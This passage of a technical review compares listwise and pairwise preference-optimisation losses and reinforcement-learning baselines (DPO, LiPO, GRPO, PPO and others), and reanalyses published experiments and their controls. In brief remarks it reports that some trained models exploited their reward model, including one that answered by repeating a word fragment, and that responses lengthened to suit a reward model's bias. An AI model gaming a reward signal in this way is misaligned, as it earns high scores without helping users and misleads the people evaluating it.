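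L = Σ Δᵢⱼ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

over all pairs in which response i has the higher label. The weight Δᵢⱼ is the difference between the two gains multiplied by the difference between the two values of 1/log₂(1 + position). The positions come from the policy's current scores. Δᵢⱼ is exactly the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses traded places.

| Pair | Gain difference | Position difference | Δ | DPO's push | Lambda-loss push |
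|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.129 | 0.354 | 0.046 |
| A over C | 0.794 | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.214 | 0.085 |
| B over C | 0.444 | 0.131 | 0.058 | 0.332 | 0.019 |

The pair A over C gets the largest push, 57% of the total. In DPO on all pairs, the same pair gets the smallest push, 24%, because the policy already separates A and C well. If C's score rose to 1, C would take first place and Δ for A over B would fall from 0.129 to 0.046, even though the scores of A and B had not changed.

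Other researchers train on the metric itself. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides DCG by its highest possible value, so a perfect order gets 1. In the example, the order A, C, B gets 0.95 and C, B, A gets 0.68. NDCG is non-differentiable because it involves sorting (*Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*, 2024). A small change in a response's score usually leaves the order unchanged, so there is no gradient to train on.

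Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, replace the sort with a smooth approximation. For each position i, they compute how far each response occupies it:

row i = softmax[((K + 1 − 2i)s − d)/T]

Here s is the list of scores, d holds each response's total distance from all the other scores, and T is a temperature. With T = 1, the weights for first place are 0.62 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.04 for C. The method then rescales the full table of weights until every row and column sums to 1, uses it to average the gains at each position, and computes NDCG from those averages. The loss is the negative of this NDCG.

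In the example, this smoothed NDCG is about 0.94 even though the order is already perfect, so training can raise it only by widening the gaps between the scores. Zhao, Wang and Yin argue for NDCG because it requires only the right order, yet the smoothed version also rewards margins. When they lowered the temperature to follow true NDCG more closely, performance tended to fall. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for this smooth loss than for NDCG as a training target. Removing the rescaling also lowered the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model over its SFT version from 64.3% to 57.3%.

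### Ranked choice

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) builds on economists' models of how people choose from a set. Its framework, ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), replaces the utilities in any such model with the implicit reward and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. The judge can either pick only the best response or rank the top k.

Under the multinomial logit model, the loss for a single best response is the first stage of list-MLE, and the loss for a top-k ranking is the first k stages. With three responses, a top-2 ranking determines the full order, so the loss is again 1.003.

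The other model, a version of the Mallows model, depends only on positions. If d responses in the set are better than a given one, the judge picks that one with probability

φ^d/(1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1))

where φ, between 0 and 1, measures how inconsistent the choices are. With three responses and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, however far apart the rewards lie. Counting the better responses again involves jumps, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a logistic function:

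- single best: L = −log φ · Σ_{i>1} σ(sᵢ − s₁)
- top k: L = −log φ · [Σ_{i<k} (K − i) σ(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) + Σ_{j>k} σ(sⱼ − sₖ)]

They estimate φ separately for each prompt from the entropy of the model's predictions, so prompts with more consistent preferences count for more. With φ = 0.5, the single-best loss in the example is 0.39 and the top-2 loss is 0.72.

By the removal test, the single-best Mallows loss is pairwise, since deleting C leaves the term for A and B unchanged. The top-k loss is listwise only because its factor K − i depends on the length of the list. The larger difference from DPO is the use of σ without a logarithm, which makes the gradient shrink when the policy gets a pair badly wrong, as in APO-zero.

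### The LiPO experiment

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these losses in 2024. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The SFT policy generated eight responses per prompt, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled them. The pairwise losses used every pair in the list. The table gives win rates against the SFT target, judged by that reward model and by PaLM 2.

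| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-MSE | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Point-sigmoid | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| List-MLE | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| Lambda-loss (LiPO-λ) | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

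List-MLE is the cleanest test of a listwise loss in this table because it was trained on the same responses as DPO, in the same order, and neither method uses the sizes of the labels. List-MLE did no better than DPO on either task.

The low scores of the pointwise and softmax losses are less informative because β was 0.05 for every loss, and a value that suits one loss may not suit another. In point-MSE, for example, the labels are average probabilities of winning, so they average 0.5 over a list. Matching a label of 0.5 at this β requires a log-ratio of 10, which means making a typical response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. But the responses were sampled from the reference policy, and the average log-ratio over fresh samples from that policy can never be above zero. The policy could therefore approach these targets only by memorising the training responses.

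The softmax loss had the opposite problem. A response that beats all seven others has a label of at most 0.94, so the loss is minimised when the response's score exceeds an average response's by at most log(0.94/0.5) = 0.63, whereas DPO would keep widening that gap. Liu and colleagues offer the related explanation that the softmax loss works best with sparse labels, such as clicks on search results, and here every response had a substantial label.

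LiPO-λ's lead could come from fitting the evaluator more closely. The same reward model was used to label the lists, select a checkpoint from each run and compute the main score, and LiPO-λ is the only one of the top four losses that uses the sizes of that model's labels. On TL;DR, its lead over DPO shrank from 2.1 points with the reward model to 1.2 with PaLM 2, and the 95% confidence intervals for the win rates judged by PaLM 2 overlap. On the helpfulness data, though, the lead grew from 1.5 points to 3.1, which is hard to explain as overfitting to the reward model.

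Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. Shown one summary from each of three models, they chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and list-MLE's 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy and PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1.0 on dialogue. In a further test on human rankings of three responses, LiPO-λ scored 27.1% and DPO 25.5%, but the test had only 155 prompts, so the gap is equivalent to two or three prompts.

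This advantage may come partly from the label sizes and partly from the ranking positions. Liu and colleagues tried lambda weights with either factor held constant, and the full weights worked best on both datasets. They also found that most losses worked better with more than two responses per list, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

### Four ways of reducing a list to pairs

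Liu and colleagues gave their pairwise baselines every pair. Many other papers give DPO only the best and worst responses in each list, so the listwise method has more responses to learn from as well as a different loss. The table compares four pairwise controls for a list of eight. The last column shows how many of the full ranking's 15.3 bits of information each control uses, assuming every order is equally likely beforehand. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

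| Control | Pairs | Responses seen | What it uses | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 1 | 2 | One comparison | 1 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 2 | Which responses are best and worst | 5.8 |
| Best against each other response | 7 | 8 | Which response is best | 3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 8 | The full order | 15.3 |

Comparing list-MLE with DPO on **all pairs** isolates the effect of the loss, because both use the same responses and the same order. For a softmax loss with all its weight on one response, the matching control is DPO on **best against each other response**, since neither method uses the ranking of the other seven. Lambda-loss needs a stricter control, in which DPO also weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' labels.

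A researcher can isolate the effect of the data by keeping DPO's loss and changing only the pairs. With eight ranked responses per prompt, pairing the best response with each of the others, instead of only the worst, adds six responses but removes the information about which is worst. Using all pairs then adds the order of the other seven responses, but no new responses.

**One random pair** represents an ordinary pairwise dataset as long as the pair stays the same throughout training. If the program draws a new pair each time it returns to a prompt, it will eventually use the whole list, and on average its gradient will point the same way as the gradient from all pairs. This makes it a noisier version of training on all pairs that needs less compute.

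Training on only the best and worst responses is still a legitimate baseline for practical comparisons, because many developers prepare their data this way. Finding the best and worst requires labelling all eight responses, so the labels cost the same as for a listwise method. But a gain over this baseline doesn't show that the listwise loss is responsible.

### What the controls show

Zhao, Wang and Yin ran three of these four controls. They assembled lists of eight responses to UltraFeedback prompts and labelled them with a reward model. At most four responses in each list came from the original dataset, and the rest came from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. They used the same learning rate for every method and tried four values of β. The table averages four win rates against the SFT model, two from reward models and two from GPT-4 Turbo on general benchmarks. The Mistral results come from the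 2024 version of the paper.

| Training signal | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| Hinge loss, all pairs | 59.7 | 79.3 |
| List-MLE | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| Lambda-loss | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| Smoothed NDCG | 60.2 | 80.9 |

For Mistral, smoothed NDCG beats DPO trained on best-against-worst pairs by 13.5 points. Changing the pairs accounts for 10.9 of those points and changing the loss for 2.6. However, the change of pairs also involved a change in β, because best-against-worst pairs worked best with a β of 0.01 and the other methods with 0.05. The full order seems to add little, since DPO did slightly better when its pairs showed only which response was best. The paper likewise concludes that the length of the list matters more than the number of comparisons.

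Most of the differences between the losses are too small to trust. The reward models judged 1,968 prompts, so each of their win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On Qwen2 0.5B, one reward model gave smoothed NDCG a win rate of 64.3% and DPO on all pairs 63.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, smoothed NDCG won 61.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons and lambda-loss won 60.4%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Zhao, Wang and Yin also had people judge 300 pairs of answers, divided among three opponents. Smoothed NDCG won 55% against DPO and 54% against LiPO-λ, but with about 100 pairs per opponent, either result could easily be chance.

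Tang and Feng report larger gains. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on sets of five. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-2 ranking | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
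| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Multinomial logit, top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Mallows, single best | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows, top 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

With pairs alone, the Mallows model raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 40.2% to 48.7%, and top-2 rankings added another 4.3 points. Changing −log σ to σ and weighting each prompt therefore raised the win rate about twice as much as the lists did, although Tang and Feng present these results as evidence for richer feedback.

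On length-controlled win rate, the best Mallows method leads DPO by only 0.7 points and trails SimPO by 2.2. Its large gain in raw win rate almost disappears once the benchmark corrects for length, which suggests that the answers became longer. Top-2 Mallows had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO with Gemma 2 9B (55.6% against 58.0%) but a higher one with Mistral 7B Instruct (29.6% against 23.3%).

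Training DPO on all pairs should isolate the effect of the loss. A top-2 ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, four won by the best response and three by the second. Multinomial logit, trained on the same rankings, scored 7.1 points higher than all-pairs DPO with length control. But all-pairs DPO also scored 8.2 points below ordinary DPO, whereas more pairs had helped in Zhao, Wang and Yin's experiments. Its settings may simply have been unsuitable, since it did much worse with more information. With seven pairs per prompt, each pass through the data has seven times as many updates unless the batches grow to match, so a learning rate chosen for one pair per prompt could be too high.

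Longer rankings brought no further benefit. With five responses, the Mallows loss had a raw win rate of 53.0% when it used only the top 2 places, 52.6% with the top 3 and 51.1% with the full order, all within about one standard error of each other. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and add noise. Training took 3.5 hours with five responses and 2.3 hours with pairs.

### Ties and wrong rankings

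Mathematics and programming problems produce many ties, because a checker marks most answers simply right or wrong. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose GraphDPO, which compares each response only with strictly worse ones:

ℓᵢ = −log[exp(sᵢ)/(exp(sᵢ) + Σ_{worse j} exp(sⱼ))]

The loss averages this over all responses that have at least one worse response in the list, and it never compares two correct answers with each other. The experiments used Qwen3 4B models and eight sampled answers per prompt, and DPO used the best and worst of the same eight.

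| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| List-MLE (PRO) | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Lambda-loss (LiPO-λ) | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

These results are averages over several training runs, and GraphDPO's lead is much larger than the variation between runs. The reason for the lead is less certain. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute it to the handling of ties and describe LiPO as needing a strict order. However, LiPO's published lambda-loss already gives tied pairs no weight, and it still scored 2.7 points below GraphDPO on GSM8K. The comparison also omits DPO trained on every pair of one right and one wrong answer, a control that would skip ties as well.

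The study's test of list length adds to the doubt. With only two answers per prompt, GraphDPO's preference loss is identical to DPO's. Yet GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K in this setting, 1.7 points more than DPO scored with the best and worst of eight answers. Something other than the preference loss must explain this gap, such as the extra KL penalty in GraphDPO's full objective, the choice of pairs or chance.

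Wrong rankings are a separate problem. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that a share ρ of each label might be as wrong as possible:

L = (1 − ρ) · (list-MLE on the given ranking) + ρ · (list-MLE on the worst ranking)

The worst ranking is the one to which the policy assigns the lowest probability, and sorting the responses by current score from lowest to highest provably always gives this ranking. In the example it is C, B, A, with a loss of 2.94, so ρ = 0.05 gives a total of 1.10. For two responses in the right order, this objective is conservative DPO with ε = ρ.

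The experiments trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses and measured Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary DPO used one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

| Training labels | Model | DPO | List-MLE | Robust list-MLE, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Clean | 8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
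| Closest pair swapped in every list | 0.6B | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Closest pair swapped in every list | 8B | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in every list | 0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Wrong response on top in every list | 8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

List-MLE beat DPO on clean labels only for the larger model. Its advantage was clearest when every list had a wrong response ranked first. This has a simple explanation if DPO takes the top-ranked response as its chosen one, because every pair then has the wrong winner, while list-MLE still learns the correct order of the other three responses. DPO trained on all pairs would also keep that order.

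Wu and colleagues also trained online, with a reward model ranking the policy's own samples. In these experiments they varied the list length under the same loss. Without the robust term, lists of four responses were not consistently better than lists of two. The 8-billion-parameter model beat its SFT version on 67.2% of prompts with lists of two and 65.6% with lists of four. With the robust term at ρ = 0.05, the rates were 69.5% and 71.9%. The best ρ differed between the two model sizes, so part of the improvement may come from picking the best of several settings.

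The most recent proposal is listwise in its data more than in its loss. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, derive a family of objectives, f-RPO, that treats high-ranked and low-ranked responses as samples from two distributions and trains the policy to tell them apart. With their weights, one of the two main versions reduces for three responses to

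L = ½[−(6/9) σ(s₁) − (1/9) σ(s₂) + (7/9) σ(s₃)]

No term in the f-RPO loss contains more than one score. Adding 1 to every score in the example changes the loss from −0.114 to −0.087, so f-RPO fails the constant-shift test and is a pointwise loss that uses ranks as labels. For two responses, it equals half the APO-zero loss.

Haldar and colleagues compared it with list-MLE and the Mallows loss on lists of five, starting from base models without instruction tuning. GPT-4.1-mini judged each trained model's answers against those of its own base model.

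| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-MLE | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, version above | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

A pointwise loss therefore beat two ranking losses by a wide margin, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The starting model may explain the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO, whose loss has nearly the same shape, beat DPO on some models only without an SFT stage. List-MLE also failed to beat the untrained Llama 8B, which suggests that its settings or starting model suited it badly.

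The same study compared list-MLE with DPO on pairs for an equal number of training steps. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the correlation between the model's ranking and the target ranking was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after DPO and 0.113 after list-MLE. On two other models, list-MLE led by about 0.005. If each batch has the same number of examples, list-MLE processes five responses for every two that DPO does over the same number of steps, so its small lead may come from the additional responses.

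## Baselines without a preference loss: fine-tuning, best-of-N and reinforcement learning

In many of the listwise experiments, a reward model ranked the policy's own responses. A developer with such a model can also use it without a preference loss, either to pick the best of several answers or to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Both are baselines for a preference method. The starting model and SFT are also baselines, and they need no reward model.

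### The starting model and SFT on chosen responses

Comparing the preference-trained model with its starting model shows whether training helped, and comparing it with SFT on the chosen responses shows whether the rejected ones added anything. SFT is easy to run because it needs only one model in memory and no sampling.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a starting model, an SFT model and a model trained with SFT and then DPO, for several teams that each built their own training data. On 150 prompts, the first team's DPO model beat the starting model 53 times and lost 10 times. The rest were ties or cases where both models failed. The DPO model beat the SFT model only 15 times and lost 16 times, so without the SFT baseline, the improvement over the starting model could have been mistaken for a success of preference training. The second team's DPO model beat its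 SFT model 56 times and lost 36 times.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The starting model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

We can calculate how often best-of-N beats a single response from the starting model, as scored by the reward model. Suppose the starting model writes one more response as an opponent. Each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Zhang and Ranganath cite a result that this trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is close to that of reward maximisation with a KL penalty. A trained policy that only matches best-of-N with the same reward model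 therefore improves on the starting model no more than selection does, although it uses less compute per request because it writes one response instead of N.

Selection can be very effective when a checker replaces the reward model. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B on counting problems with single-integer answers. The untrained model got 42.5% of its sampled answers right, but with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, it solved 98 of them at least once. Models trained with GRPO solved about 96. Training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at all. Choosing the right attempt requires a checker that knows the answer, so the untrained model's 98 is an upper limit on what best-of-64 could achieve with a reward model.

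Best-of-N cloning distils this selection into the policy. The model generates N responses to each training prompt, the reward model selects one, and SFT trains the policy to imitate it. SFT on the chosen responses in an ordinary preference dataset is the case N = 2, provided the starting model generated both responses. In that case, even a policy that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would beat the starting model only two-thirds of the time. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that SFT on preferred responses need not reach the highest possible win rate, even when its loss is minimised.

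### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning also uses the policy's own responses, but it learns from bad ones as well as good ones. **REINFORCE**, the simplest of these algorithms, samples a response, obtains its reward r and changes the policy in the direction

(r − b) · ∇log π(y|x)

The number b is an estimate of the expected reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a "baseline", a term unrelated to the baselines in this report. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. If two responses earn rewards of 9 and 10, REINFORCE without b makes each more likely whenever it is sampled, but with b = 9.5 it makes the worse response less likely.

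**PPO** estimates the expected reward with a second network, the critic, which *SALT* (2026) describes as often about the size of the policy. PPO can also reuse a batch of responses for several updates. To keep these updates small, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. If the limit is 20%, a token in a better-than-expected response no longer contributes to the policy-gradient update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled.

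**GRPO** replaces the critic with a group of responses to the same prompt. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses groups of eight. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the same advantage applies to all of the response's tokens. If two of the eight answers are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty.

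The table compares typical costs. A program that checks answers can replace the reward model in mathematics and similar tasks.

| Baseline | Responses sampled per prompt | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | None | Policy |
| Best-of-N | N for every user request | Policy, reward model |
| Best-of-N cloning | N in training | Policy, reward model |
| REINFORCE | 1 or more in training | Policy, reward model, reference policy |
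| PPO | 1 or more in training | Policy, critic, reward model, reference policy |
| GRPO | A group in training, often 8 or 16 | Policy, reward model, reference policy |
| Offline DPO | None | Policy, reference policy |
| Online DPO | 2 or more in training | Policy, reward model, reference policy |

### Separating the data from the loss

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in their training data as well as their losses. DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, which another model may have written, while PPO trains on responses that the current policy has just written and a reward model has scored. If PPO performs better, the fresh responses could be the reason.

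There is also a theoretical reason to expect the source of the responses to matter. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data covered every response, DPO would have the same optimal policy however the responses were sampled. For preferences that need not follow that model, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) defines DPO's optimum relative to the distribution the responses are sampled from.

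Online DPO makes a fairer comparison possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst become the chosen and rejected response, and the policy takes a DPO step before writing new ones. Online DPO thus has the data of reinforcement learning and the loss of DPO. Four training runs would show where an advantage comes from:

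1. DPO on the original preference pairs
2. DPO on responses that the starting model wrote and the reward model labelled
3. Online DPO with the same prompts and reward model
4. GRPO with the same prompts and reward model

Runs 1 and 2 differ in their responses and labels. Runs 2 and 3 differ only in how fresh the responses are, and runs 3 and 4 differ mainly in the loss.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues carried out the last three of these runs with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one set of models on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers, and another on real users' requests to ChatGPT, using a reward model to score the responses. They also tried "semi-online" DPO, in which an older copy of the policy writes the responses and is updated only every few steps.

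| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Replacing offline with online data raised DPO's score by 5.0 points on Math500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the DPO loss with GRPO then lowered the scores by 0.6 and 7.9 points. On Arena-Hard, GRPO was 3.9 points ahead with GPT-4o as judge but 5.1 points behind with GPT-4. Switching to online data therefore mattered much more than changing the loss. The data did not have to be completely fresh, since DPO did as well in mathematics when the copy of the model that wrote the responses was updated only every 100 steps.

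The large gains in chat come with caveats. Responses grew longer during online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards long answers. They tried to limit this by selecting checkpoints with a length-corrected reward. Online DPO on chat requests also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. All the runs started from one model, so the small differences between online DPO and GRPO may not hold for other models.

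Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO on old responses, because they saw no theoretical justification for it. Yao and colleagues offer one in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, showing that a close relative of GRPO can be understood as a method for data from other policies, provided that the updates are regularised and the data suitably weighted. An offline GRPO run would complete the comparison by showing whether old data harms performance equally under the two losses.

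### PPO against DPO in 2024

Early disputes over PPO and DPO rarely separated the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) makes its theoretical case with three possible responses. The only preference in the data is for the first over the second, and the reference policy never gives the third. DPO's loss falls to zero once the second response has a probability of zero, even if the policy gives the third one 90% of the time. PPO would avoid such a policy, because its KL penalty is infinite if the policy ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives.

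Zhang and Ranganath make the same objection to training on fixed pairs, but online DPO would largely avoid the problem. As soon as the policy began to give the third response, the reward model would score it, and it would appear in the training pairs.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many datasets and benchmarks. It says DPO takes less computing, time and engineering effort, and notes that only PPO trained on newly generated responses. Spangher and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding that PPO can slightly outperform DPO on several benchmarks. They also recount a separate dispute over whether PPO was worth its complexity. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues argued that REINFORCE and a variant that samples several responses could outperform PPO, but Spangher and colleagues say the hyperparameter search in that paper was limited.

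Zhang and Ranganath offer an explanation for PPO's mixed record. In theory, reward maximisation under a KL penalty is closely tied to win rate, unlike DPO's loss. But in their experiments, methods that maximise win rate directly did worse than the theory predicts because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted the results better than the choice of objective did. They recommend running such methods with several random seeds, so one disappointing PPO run is weak evidence against PPO.

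### Spangher and colleagues' benchmark

Spangher and colleagues tried to settle these disputes with a much larger search, which took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. An earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covered 16 algorithms. The 2025 paper gives the number of algorithms as both 16 and 17, and its table of win rates has 18 rows.

Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned for its task, either TL;DR summarisation or answering requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 2-billion-parameter reward model supplied the reward for both tasks. For summaries, the researchers also tried a rule-based reward that scored word overlap with a human summary and penalised length.

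They tried three values for each of three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, and a setting specific to the algorithm, such as GRPO's group size. They chose the best runs by reward and word overlap, then compared them with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table gives win rates for the main methods, according to reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 2B judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 7B judge |
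|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with b | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| IPO | 66 | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64 | 68 | 52 | 58 |
| RSO | 58 | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| DRO | 58 | 61 | 52 | 58 |
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| KTO | 52 | 57 | 56 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 48 | 49 | 52 |

The other seven methods, most of them older reinforcement learning algorithms, won between 35% and 64% of comparisons with the larger judge.

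Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the consistent leaders. The table supports this for DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE. IPO and best-of-N cloning did well only on summaries. On the other task, IPO was no better than the SFT model, and RSO beat both of them. The order within the leading group is uncertain because a win rate on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the judge was only about 70% accurate.

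Their DPO was online, so the results show that the DPO loss performs about as well as GRPO and REINFORCE when all three have fresh data, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. They do not show how DPO performs on fixed pairs, which is how most developers use it. For summaries, the best value of β was 0 with either reward. In the standard DPO loss, a β of 0 would make every margin zero and fix the loss at log 2, so training would have no effect. β must therefore mean something else in this study, and its values do not carry over to ordinary DPO code.

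PPO's poor result is hard to attribute to the algorithm. Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO restricts its updates too much, but the PPO-specific setting in their search was the sampling temperature. They did not vary the limit on changes in token probability or the critic's learning rate, which would test the explanation directly. For DPO, GRPO and both forms of REINFORCE, the best learning rate on every task was the lowest one in the search, 10⁻⁷, so the true optimum may be lower. Some runs also exploited the reward model, and one model answered a prompt by repeating a fragment of a word.

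### Whether GRPO is a form of DPO

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is DPO in disguise. Suppose that m of the K answers in a group are right and n are wrong. The formula for the advantage gives each right answer √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Without PPO's limit on changes and the KL penalty, the group's update is

(√(mn)/K) · (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

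where each gradient is that of the response's log-probability. The difference in brackets is the average over every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and DPO also pushes along such differences. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result, describing the two methods as equivalent "up to positive weighting".

The weights matter, however. GRPO gives all pairs from the same group the same weight and keeps widening the margin as long as the group contains both right and wrong answers, whereas DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows. The equivalence covers many other methods, because any loss that always widens the margin between log-probabilities has positive weights of this kind.

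Gaikwad reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter definition, under which a pair's treatment may not depend on the other responses in the group. In Gaikwad's example, two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 form a group and have advantages of 1 and −1, a difference of 2. If responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 join the group, that difference falls to about 0.9. DPO treats a pair the same way regardless of the other responses. The two papers are compatible because Gaikwad compares the sizes of the updates and the other paper compares their directions.

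Wu, Ma and colleagues tested their view by training models with GRPO using only two answers per prompt, which should have failed if GRPO needed an accurate estimate of the average reward. Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, this version reached 98.1% of the score of GRPO with 16 answers, using an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. That percentage includes what the models could already do before training. For the model that the paper calls DS-1.5B, the average over five benchmarks was 33.3% before training, 42.2% with two answers per prompt and 43.8% with 16. Using two answers therefore gave 96% of the 16-answer score but only 85% of the improvement.

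The experiment shows that small groups are often sufficient, but it includes no DPO run, so it cannot show that GRPO and DPO perform equally well. Li found that a variant of GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and presents this as partly contradicting the equivalence. But the DPO model was trained on fixed data, so the gap may come from GRPO's use of fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison is a better test because it used fresh data for both losses, and it found nearly identical scores in mathematics.

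### What wrong answers and fresh samples add

Chaudhry's study compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates only the correct answers. Both methods used the same prompts and answer-checking program. For fine-tuning, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each prompt in advance, and Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each of the three prompt sets. GRPO used a single published recipe with no further search, so better tuning could not explain any advantage for GRPO.

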